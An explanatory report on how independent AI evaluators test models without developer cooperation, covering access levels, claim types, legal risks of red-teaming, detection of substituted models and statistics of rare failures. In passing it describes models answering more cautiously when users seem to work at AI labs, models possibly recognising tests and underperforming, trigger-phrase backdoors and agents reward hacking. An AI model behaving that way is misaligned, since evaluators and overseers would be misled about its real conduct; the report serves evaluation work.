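# What outside AI evaluators can and cannot establish without developer cooperation

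## What outside evaluators are asked to establish

An outside evaluator is a person or organization that tests AI systems, or judges the companies that develop them, without being part of those companies. Evaluators who check claims or compliance against a standard are usually called auditors, but usage varies. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 commentary from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, groups auditing, evaluation and verification together as "third-party AI assessment".

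An outside evaluation usually starts with a claim that somebody needs to rely on. A hospital about to buy a chatbot has the developer's assurance that it will not invent drug doses. A regulator has a company's published promise to test for dangerous abilities before each release, and a journalist has a tip that a popular assistant treats some users worse than others. Each wants to know whether the claim is true. If the developer will not help, the evaluator has only the product that any customer can buy and whatever the company has published.

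Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. A few evaluators have since gained much deeper access. In October, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from the non-profit METR. In November, OpenAI named four organisations that would work inside the company in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. California and dozens of countries want to make audits compulsory, according to LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Yet no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves, as Krywko reported in September 2026 in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Until one does, anyone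 reading an evaluator's verdict has to ask what access the evaluator had and what sort of claim the verdict is about.

### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes three terms from security and software testing and adds a fourth for AI.

- Black-box access is the ability to send inputs to a system and see its outputs, and nothing more. Every customer has it, through a chat window or through an API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model and receives replies.
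- Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, or the raw reasoning it writes out before an answer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR raw reasoning from their most capable internal models for a pilot in early 2026, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes.
- White-box access is full access to a model's weights, the numbers that training fixes and that determine its behaviour, and to its activations, the values it computes while it processes an input. It usually includes the ability to retrain the model.
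- Outside-the-box access is non-public information about how the developer built the system and uses it: training data, logs, internal test results, interviews with staff. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of an Anthropic risk report, the reviewers had five passages that the public version left out, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

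White-box access includes grey-box access, which includes black-box access. Outside-the-box access is separate from all three, since an evaluator can read training records without access to the weights. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) as white-box access, but Brundage and colleagues classify custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box access, along with "helpful-only" models, which have minimal safety restrictions. Two audit reports could therefore use the same label for different things, so a list of what the evaluator could see and do is more useful to readers than the label.

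Developer cooperation is anything the developer gives an evaluator beyond what an ordinary customer or reader of public documents gets. With a closed model, anything beyond black-box access generally requires either cooperation or legal compulsion. Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download the weights, which gives outsiders white-box access without asking the developer. But outsiders still can't see how the company trained the model or what its own tests found. Researchers disagree about how much access an evaluator needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any audit and is often enough with modest additions, while Casper and colleagues argue for much more.

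### Who evaluates AI systems

The best-known evaluators are small specialist groups. METR, a non-profit, assesses what AI agents can do and what risks they pose. Transluce, also a non-profit, studies how models behave. Its *Governance* page records that it founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that sets standards for the field. SecureBio works on biological risks. Apollo Research, best known for testing models for deception, announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and setting up a team to build safety products (Apollo Research, 2026), though it often appears in lists of non-profits.

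Governments have their own testers. The UK AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, far more than any of the non-profits. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is much smaller. Brundage and colleagues report that both have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. They put the whole specialised workforce for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, at a few hundred full-time employees in January 2026.

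Academics test public products and open-weight models, usually without asking permission. Commercial firms such as the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen evaluate for clients, and Accenture is one of Anthropic's outside evaluators. Rating projects such as AI Lab Watch, SaferAI's ratings and the AI Safety Index grade companies, mostly from the safety policies they publish. Cen and Alur distinguish auditors whom a company hires from those it does not, and count journalists, regulators and non-profits among the latter. Evaluators without a contract can choose their questions but may have to answer them with black-box access, while those with a contract may see much more, on terms the developer has helped to write.

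### Six kinds of claim

Before testing anything, an evaluator has to work out exactly what the claim is. Many claims by AI companies are too vague to be worth checking. Brundage and colleagues give the example "we thought about safety before deploying this system", which an auditor could confirm without learning anything useful. Claims specific enough to check usually fall into one of six kinds, each requiring different evidence.

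An existence claim is a claim that a system can do something or does it. One example is the claim that a coding agent can permanently delete files its user needs. A genuine log of one such deletion is enough to prove it.

A rate claim also states how often the system does something. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, complains that many evaluations never measure how often models create software vulnerabilities. New York City already requires a form of rate measurement. Under its Local Law 144, employers who use automated hiring tools must obtain an independent bias audit every year, which tests for disparate impact on protected groups. A rate such as "2% of outputs" means little unless the evaluator says which requests the model was given, because a model that rarely writes insecure code for simple web pages might often do so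 for login systems.

An absence claim is a claim that a system never, or almost never, does something. Developers' most important safety claims tend to take this form, such as the claim that a model will not give anyone workable instructions for a biological weapon, however they ask. Specialist organisations such as FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to disprove such claims with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. The claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability altogether is also an absence claim.

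Evaluators are also asked to establish identity, meaning that the model under test is the one the public gets. Brundage and colleagues list, among the practical obstacles evaluators face, providers that swap in weaker models without telling anyone when their servers are overloaded. Some substitutes are quantised, meaning that the provider has stored the weights at lower numerical precision to save computing power. Identity matters to every other claim about a system's behaviour. Cen and Alur argue that black-box evidence has a special strength because an auditor can attribute it definitively to the AI system. This is true of whichever system produced the answers, but that isn't necessarily the system the provider said it was supplying, or the one that will be running next week.

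A cause claim explains why a system behaves as it does. Krywko describes an experiment that supports such a claim, which Transluce reported in August 2026. The researchers gave frontier models the same tasks and varied only the identity of the user. When the user appeared to work at an AI lab, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical, though the effects were small on average. Because only the identity changed, the experiment is good evidence that it made the difference, and Transluce could establish this from the outside. It is harder to establish how the identity affected the answers. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person. Newer models no longer do, and Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field does not really know how to solve the problem. An outsider can often find causes in the input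 by changing one thing at a time, but causes in the weights or training data are much harder to find this way.

Conduct claims are claims that a company trains, secures and uses its models as it says it does. One example is the claim that a developer's own safety tests work well. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, agreed in November 2026, to review on site how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by gaming the measure of success). Evaluators could not learn this by questioning ChatGPT, however many questions they asked. Cen and Alur support black-box audits but accept that these cannot show developers' intentions or whether they follow best practice. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, calls for assessment of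 companies' training, deployment, oversight and safeguard practices as well as their systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before customers can buy it.

Real claims tend to mix these kinds. Suppose a company announces that its assistant will not help anyone build a weapon. This is most obviously an absence claim about the assistant's answers. It also depends on identity, because the company may have tested a different version from the one it sells, and on conduct, because a determined user can split a harmful project into harmless-looking requests across several accounts, which only the company's own monitoring is well placed to catch. An evaluator who asks a thousand forbidden questions and gets a thousand refusals has evidence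 about the assistant's answers, but almost none about whether the company tested the version it sells or would catch such a user.

### Why absence is harder to establish than existence

One reproducible transcript proves that a behaviour exists. No finite number of clean transcripts proves that it does not.

Findings need to be reproducible because anyone can fake a screenshot. The evaluator needs to publish the exact inputs, the settings, the date and the number of attempts so that others can repeat the test. A behaviour that appears once in 500 attempts is real, but readers who are told only about that one attempt will overestimate how common it is. A failed reproduction doesn't prove the original finding wrong, since the provider may have changed the model in the meantime.

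An evaluator trying to establish that a failure is absent must first account for the chance of missing it. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each request, and the requests are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the model fails once in 1,000 requests, an evaluator who sends 1,000 requests still has a 37% chance of seeing no failure. Sending about 3,000 requests lowers that chance to 5%. But 3,000 clean transcripts would also be unsurprising if the failure rate were one in 100,000, which would mean 1,000 failures a day for a service that handled 100 million requests a day.

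That calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble those the system will receive in use, which is often the weaker assumption. An attacker does not choose prompts at random and needs only one that works. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different sequences of 20 words. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but so are some jailbreaks, and a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted in a model, may respond only to one particular phrase. Casper and colleagues point out that evaluators have to use rules of thumb to choose relevant inputs, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding failures that typical test sets miss.

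For this reason Brundage and colleagues treat the worst behaviour that an evaluation finds as a lower bound on the worst the system could do. They note the same pattern in penetration testing, where companies hire experts to break into their computer systems. If the experts get in easily, the defences are poor, but if they fail, a better-funded attacker might still succeed.

A claim that a model almost never does something is easier to test than a claim that it never does. If the developer states a maximum rate and the population of requests it applies to, an outsider who can draw a fair sample of those requests can test the claim. Without such a statement, an outsider can refute a developer's safety claim with one good counterexample but cannot confirm it with any number of good results. The same is true of claims that a model lacks an ability. A model that fails a task in testing may lack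 the ability, or the evaluator may not have found the prompt, tools or number of tries that would bring it out. Evaluators call this search elicitation.

### Product testers and credit raters

Two older trades make judgements of this sort. One is product testing, which rates goods such as appliances, cars and children's toys. Some testers work for buyers. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit, buys goods in shops as any customer would, tests them and publishes scores for its members. Others work for manufacturers who need to show retailers, insurers or regulators that a product is safe. The best known of these is UL, formerly Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on 22 billion products a year. Consumer Reports is comparable to an outside AI evaluator because it has, in effect, black-box access. It judges a product by what the product does, whether or not the maker approves. But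 while a toaster stays the same after purchase, a developer can alter an AI service overnight, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's, S&P Global Ratings and Fitch judge how likely a company or government is to repay its debts. Investors use their letter grades to decide which bonds to buy and what interest to demand. These agencies resemble the evaluators who assess AI companies more than those who test models, because they assess an organisation, largely from its records. Their access also varies. The borrower often lets the agency inspect its accounts and pays for the rating, but an agency can also publish an unsolicited rating, usually from public information alone. The comparison is weakest on feedback. Anyone can check thousands of old credit ratings against whether the borrowers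 defaulted, but a claim that an AI company's precautions would prevent a rare disaster may go untested for years. Even if the disaster never happens, the precautions may not be the reason.

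## Obtaining the system and confirming which model is being tested

Consumer Reports says in *Research & Testing* that its staff and anonymous "secret shoppers" pay full price for the products it rates, mostly with money from its members. It accepts no free samples for testing. It buys house paint and food in different parts of the country because they vary by region. Maria Rerecich, its director of electronics testing, said in AppleInsider's *Inside Consumer Reports* that it sometimes borrows a product, but that the ones it rates come from ordinary shops. Its British counterpart, Which?, buys almost everything it tests.

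A free sample might sway the tester, and it might not be typical. According to Wikipedia, Consumer Reports refuses free samples partly to avoid getting better-than-average ones. A manufacturer that knows a washing machine is going to a test laboratory can pick the quietest of fifty, adjust it by hand or send a prototype with better parts. The tester's measurements would then be accurate for that machine but not for the ones customers can buy.

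### Ordinary accounts, API keys and downloaded weights

AI evaluators can get access to a system the same way the public does. An ordinary account gives them the chat product that most people use, including the developer's hidden instructions and filters. A paid API key usually gives them more direct access to the model and more control over settings, and lets them use a script to send thousands of requests. If the model is open-weight, they can download it and run it themselves.

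Results from one way of accessing a model may not hold for another. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that in a chat product it is hard to tell whether a filter caught a request, the model declined it or the interface cut the answer short. A parent who wants to know what a homework app will tell a child needs a test of the app, while a company building its own product on the API needs a test of the API with the settings it plans to use.

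Downloaded weights stay the same throughout testing. With a hosted model, the developer controls which version answers each request, so the model could change between requests. The developer can also see who is asking, since the leading models, unlike search engines, require accounts, as Longpre and colleagues note. It could therefore recognize an evaluator who signs up with a work email address and sends a well-known test set in alphabetical order.

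### What the terms of service forbid

AI companies' terms often come close to forbidding customers from looking for faults in their products. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the work that safety researchers do, including jailbreaking. The companies wrote these terms to deter misuse, but the terms also allow them to close a researcher's account or sue.

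The researchers knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator reproduced copyrighted images. The artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it harder to open new accounts.

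Researchers worry most about two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation, and security researchers have already faced claims under it. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets a company sue someone who bypasses technical protections on copyrighted works. When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

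These risks also affect which faults get reported. Longpre et al., drawing on informal discussions with colleagues, report that researchers may choose milder attacks over more dangerous ones and share their most sensitive findings only with close contacts. Much of the work they knew of used Meta's Llama models, partly because a researcher who has the weights doesn't depend on an account that a company could close. A closed model may therefore have few published failures only because fewer researchers were willing to risk testing it.

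Longpre and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a promise by the company not to punish people who follow agreed rules. In the legal part, the company promises not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy, which usually means reporting a flaw privately and waiting, often 90 days, before publishing. In the technical part, it promises not to suspend their accounts, and to offer a transparent appeal if it does so by mistake. Under the proposal, the company should not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals would not be protected just by posing as researchers, because protection would depend on what people did, judged afterwards, and anyone who broke the rules or the law would lose it. However, a company can waive only its own claims, so it can't protect a researcher who generates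 illegal images.

Adoption has been partial. After OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal, it extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", but exactly what this covered remained unclear. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which connects companies with security researchers, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. CyberScoop reported that this safe harbour builds on the US Justice Department's 2022 decision to stop prosecuting good-faith security research. It protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it, so evaluators still have to read each developer's current terms before they start.

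Protection from account suspension may also mean that evaluators lose their anonymity. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and non-profits could approve researchers and give them API keys traceable to the institution. This would help against suspensions, but the developer would then know which requests came from testers. Evaluators can run the risky tests through the protected account and repeat a sample of the harmless ones through an ordinary account. If the answers differ systematically, the protected account is not getting the same product as ordinary customers.

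### When the developer supplies the sample

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where people type a request, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model. Developers can also test unreleased models there under false names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 over the same period, and academic laboratories had none. Many of the researchers who wrote the paper work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

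Meta could see the scores of all its variants and publish only the one it preferred. The published abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a provider that tested 27 variants before making public one that ranked second. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta advertised a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, but the version on the leaderboard was not the one it had released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". When they tested the standard version, it ranked 32nd, The Decoder reported on April 12, 2025.

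Choosing the best score would have helped Meta even if all 27 variants had been identical. Suppose a company submits several copies of one model whose true score is 1200, and random variation in the votes gives each measured score a standard deviation of 10 points. The best score averages about 1206 with two copies, 1215 with ten and 1220 with 27, a gain of 20 points without any improvement in the model. In general, the expected best score is the true score plus *c* times the standard deviation, where *c* is 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27.

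Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the scores were consistent because their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, since chance alone would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time given those margins. But it does not answer the complaint, because a company that can discard the lower score benefits from this kind of chance variation.

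The two sides also disagree about how large the gain is. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in their detailed account. Arena objects that they chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this fades as new votes come in. By the formula above, a gain of 11 points from the best of 50 implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is plausible because more votes mean less noise. Arena's figure therefore seems the better estimate of the gain from luck alone.

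Real differences between variants can matter more. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that the winner may only be the best at pleasing Arena's voters. They trained a small model on increasing amounts of Arena data, and its win rate on a test made from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena points out that the first test used an AI judge and only 500 questions, so its results are weak evidence about scores on the live site. This is a fair reason to question the size of the gain, but it doesn't explain why the model didn't also improve on MMLU.

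Arena has since tightened its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, requires a developer that lists a model before its public release to confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. The score of any model tested before release stays "preliminary" until the model receives enough new votes after release. These votes remove the luck from a score that was selected for being high, since they weren't used in the selection. Developers may still test several variants privately, so readers can't tell from a score how many variants the developer tried.

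Something similar happened with OpenAI's o3. In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize, which runs a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, test a preview of the model, which scored 76% with a low computing budget and 88% with a high one. The o3 that customers could buy the following April scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium setting, according to The Decoder. OpenAI confirmed that the released model was different from the preview. ARC Prize had measured the preview correctly and said publicly what had changed, but anyone who bought o3 because of the December score would have got a much weaker model. An evaluator who does accept a pre-release model should report how many versions the developer tried, and repeat the main tests on a purchased copy after release.

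### Why simple identity tests fail

An evaluator who buys access to a model can't be sure that model is the one answering. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, and a host can save money by quietly sending some requests to a cheaper model or a compressed copy. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested the usual ways of detecting such substitutions and found weaknesses in all of them.

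Asking a model to identify itself works poorly. In tests, models usually gave their family name, but they identified their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often made a different model claim to be Llama. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style do better when the models are very different, with about 98% accuracy in earlier research. When Cai and colleagues used them to tell models from their own compressed copies, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

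Benchmark scores hardly distinguish these copies either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU and its compressed version 77.8%. A dishonest host could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Requiring replies to match exactly would flag honest hosts too. Cai and colleagues set two models to choose the most likely next word every time, which should make their output repeatable, and compared replies from several hosts with those from their own local copies. None of the 100 replies matched exactly, probably because hosts use different hardware and software.

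Some tests compare the overall pattern of replies instead. The one Cai and colleagues tried lost its power to detect substitution when only 20% of the host's replies came from another model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the evaluator sends one ordinary request to the host, generates many replies to the same request on a local copy of the model, and checks where the host's reply falls among them. Over many requests, an honest host's replies should fall evenly across the range. This test did better in the researchers' own experiments, but it assumes the evaluator knows the host's settings, which hosts seldom publish.

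### How API-TAIL detects a substitute

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests for a substitute model when the host's settings are unknown. Most settings an honest host might use make all its replies slightly more predictable, or all slightly less. A substitute model produces individual replies that still look odd after the evaluator adjusts for this shift. The test needs only the host's text and a copy of the claimed model's weights.

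1. The evaluator sends 200 varied requests and keeps one reply to each.
2. The evaluator runs the claimed model on each reply and records how likely it thought each token was. A token is a word or part of a word, and its surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability. Adding up the surprise, subtracting the total that the model would expect and dividing by the standard deviation gives the reply a score, *z*. If a reply should contain 40 units of surprise, with a standard deviation of 5, and actually contains 60, then *z* is 4.
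3. Temperature is the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. The evaluator tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of all 200 scores closest to zero. This absorbs most of the effect of the host's settings.
4. The evaluator counts the replies whose *z* is still above 3.
5. To find out how many such replies an honest host might produce, the evaluator generates text locally under 16 to 19 plausible configurations and simulates thousands of honest audits. For each configuration, the evaluator finds a count that no more than 5% of these audits exceed. The largest of these counts becomes the threshold, and a host that exceeds it fails.

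In the experiments, the thresholds were between 5 and 8 odd replies out of 200. A host that swaps 10% of its replies sends about 20 from the substitute model, so the test detects the swap if roughly a third of those look odd enough.

Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 hosted services that they judged honest, 17 offering Qwen3.8-27B and nine offering Gemma-4-31B. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. No honest service failed more than 6.9% of its simulated audits. The researchers then mixed real replies from cheaper models into text from the claimed model. With 10% of replies substituted, the test had at least a 69% chance of catching the substitution in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and reply length. Adapted versions of two earlier tests, including the one by Zhu and colleagues, caught no substitutions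 in the main short-reply comparisons once they had to allow for the same range of honest settings.

All three weaker results involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed Qwen model. On short replies, the test detected it with a power of 0.33 or 0.42, depending on the host. On long replies from the developer's own platform, the power never rose above 0.07, even when the researchers doubled the requests to 400 or substituted a quarter of the replies. This is a serious gap because an older version of the same model is a natural choice for a host that wants to cut costs unnoticed.

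A pass also doesn't rule out compression, because the list of honest configurations includes some compressed copies. A failure doesn't prove fraud either. One service, which disclosed that it added its own hidden instructions, failed 79% of short-reply audits and 99% of long-reply ones. The Qwen developer's own service failed up to 27% of the time when the researchers left word-repetition penalties off the list.

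False alarms matter most when cheating is rare. If five of 100 hosts cheat, a test that detects 69% of cheating hosts and wrongly flags 6.9% of honest ones would catch three or four cheaters and accuse six or seven honest hosts. Repeating the test may not help, since an honest host with unusual settings could fail every time. A fair evaluator would report that the replies do not fit the claimed model under the settings considered, and would ask the host to explain before calling it dishonest.

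### Closed models

API-TAIL can't test Claude, GPT or Gemini models in this way, because outsiders don't have the weights. The token probabilities that some APIs provide are a poor substitute. When Mei and colleagues used only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, the test's power on long Qwen replies fell from 0.69 to 0.08. Hardware could certify which model ran, but only if the provider installs it.

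If a reseller offers a closed model, an evaluator can compare its replies with those from the developer's own API. The evaluator can also compare a service with its own past. Both comparisons can use the test that Cai and colleagues applied to open models:

1. Send the same set of requests on two dates, several times each, with the same settings.
2. Measure how similar the replies are within each date and between dates, for example by counting the positions at which two replies have the same token.
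3. Shuffle the date labels among replies to the same request, and repeat this 1,000 times.
4. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, something has probably changed.

A detected change may mean that the developer installed a new model, rewrote its hidden instructions or moved to different hardware, and the test does not show which. A result of no change is also weak evidence that the model is the same, because this test often missed compressed copies of small models. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year, so regular monitoring needs a much lower false-alarm rate, such as 0.1%.

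Among the studies that Mei and colleagues cite, Chauvin and colleagues (2026) look for changes in a model using fewer tokens, which would make frequent checks cheaper. Jiahao Zhang, Xiuyu Li and Suhang Wang (2026) show that a provider can fake the "fingerprints" that some identity tests rely on. No test of this kind can show that the closed model on sale today is the one described in the developer's safety report. An evaluator who started monitoring on launch day would know only whether the service had changed since then.

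### What to log

Since the service may change during an evaluation, it helps to repeat a small fixed set of requests at the start, in the middle and at the end. If the replies shift, the evaluator can analyse the results from before and after separately. The log should include:

- the date and time of every request, with the time zone;
- the exact version name requested and any version name the service returned, since a general name such as "latest" can point to a new model overnight;
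- the route, including the company that hosted the model, the type of account and the country;
- all settings, including temperature, length limits, tools and any instructions the evaluator added, and a note of which settings the evaluator left at their defaults;
- full transcripts, including refusals, errors and abandoned attempts;
- for downloaded weights, a checksum, a short code calculated from the files that lets others confirm they have the same ones.

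Full transcripts can also help confirm later which model was tested. API-TAIL needs only the requests, the replies and the weights, so if a developer publishes a closed model's weights after retiring it, evaluators can check whether that model produced the replies in their old transcripts.

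## Measuring behaviour through the public interface

Evaluators who have bought access can send requests, log the responses and count the results. This can show that a model has an ability or a fault, how often the fault appears on a stated set of tasks, and whether results differ between two products or two groups of users. The reliability of these findings usually depends more on which requests the evaluators chose than on how many they sent.

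### Why a measured ability is a floor

A model's test score is a lower bound on what it can do, unless answers to the test had leaked into its training data. Under other conditions, the model might solve problems that it failed in the test, and its score could be much higher.

A model's score can differ greatly between test setups. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, from a run that used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

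The two setups use different harnesses, the programs that show the game to the model, pass on its moves and decide how much of the past it can see. OpenAI had examined the standard harness in July, after an earlier model did badly, and described two problems in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest part of the record of play once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

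OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize saw the same pattern when it ran both setups itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, had best scores of 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the adapted one. At low reasoning effort, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%.

Both scores are valid. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, which helps when comparing models. But the higher score is more useful for judging whether a model could do something dangerous, since a determined user would turn on the same settings, which were available to any API customer.

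Extra attempts can also raise the lower bound on a model's ability. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each independent try, it has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 50 tries and a 95% chance in 150. One success is enough for someone who can tell when an answer works, such as a person trying to break into a server. Evaluators can therefore report how the score changed with more tries, better tools and more spending. If the score was still rising when the budget ran out, the model's real ability is probably higher. Retraining might raise the score further, but outsiders usually can't retrain a closed model. The score may also understate the model's ability if the model recognises a test and underperforms.

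### How much failure a clean record allows

For failures, the evaluator often wants an upper limit. As the first section showed, a model that fails once in 1,000 independent requests has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 without a failure. The same calculation gives a general rule. Set the chance of a clean record, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

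If an evaluator runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one such evaluation in 20 would come out clean. The bound comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate *p*, using ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*.

| Clean independent trials | Failure rate the result still allows | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
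|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

One failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*. An evaluator who sees one failure in 3,000 trials can rule out rates above roughly 1 in 630.

### Why repeats count for less

The rule applies only to independent trials, which tests of AI agents rarely provide. Writing a realistic scenario takes days, but running it again takes minutes, so evaluators tend to write a few scenarios and run each many times.

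Here is an illustration with invented numbers. An evaluator writes 25 scenarios, runs an agent 40 times on each, and sees no failures in 1,000 runs. The 3/*n* rule would put the failure rate below 0.3%. But two runs of one scenario are more alike than runs of two different scenarios, because an agent that behaves well in a scenario once will probably do so again. Statisticians measure this with the within-scenario correlation, ρ. It is 0 if a repeat tells the evaluator as much as a new scenario would, and 1 if repeats always give the same result. With *m* runs per scenario, the evaluator has to divide the number of runs by the design effect:

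1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.3 = 12.7. The 1,000 runs are then equivalent to about 79 independent runs, and the limit is 3/79, or nearly 4%.

Running each scenario more times would hardly help. With 400 runs of each of the 25 scenarios, the evaluator would have 10,000 runs but only as much information as about 83 independent runs would give, and further repeats could not add much. A thousand different scenarios, run once each, would give 1,000 independent runs. Suppose, for example, that the agent always fails in 5% of all possible scenarios and never fails in the rest. A random sample of 25 scenarios would miss all the bad ones 28% of the time, and repeating the sampled scenarios would not reveal the failures.

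The evaluator cannot estimate ρ from a clean record, because every result is the same. They can use a value from other models that failed on these scenarios. Counting each scenario once is more cautious and gives a limit of about 12%.

*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that standard errors can more than triple after accounting for repeated sampling of the same item. The increase is similar in the illustration, where the standard error would grow by a factor of the square root of 12.7, or about 3.6.

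### Estimating failures too rare to see

With 10,000 replies, an evaluator can't directly measure the rate of a failure that happens once in a million requests. The evaluator can instead score each reply for how close it came to the failure, then estimate the rate from how quickly higher scores become rarer. Suppose the evaluator defines a score above 100 as real harm, and finds that one reply in 100 scores above 60, one in 1,000 above 70, and one in 10,000 above 80. If the trend continues, one reply in a million will score above 100.

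This estimate is fragile because its last step rests on a single reply and because it assumes that the worst replies come from the same process as the fairly bad ones. That assumption fails if the model has a backdoor. The mix of requests can also change. Once somebody posts a working jailbreak online, thousands of people may copy it, and a one-in-a-million failure can quickly become common.

### How often agents cheat

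In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking in 20 models. The models act as agents on ordinary tasks, and the published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

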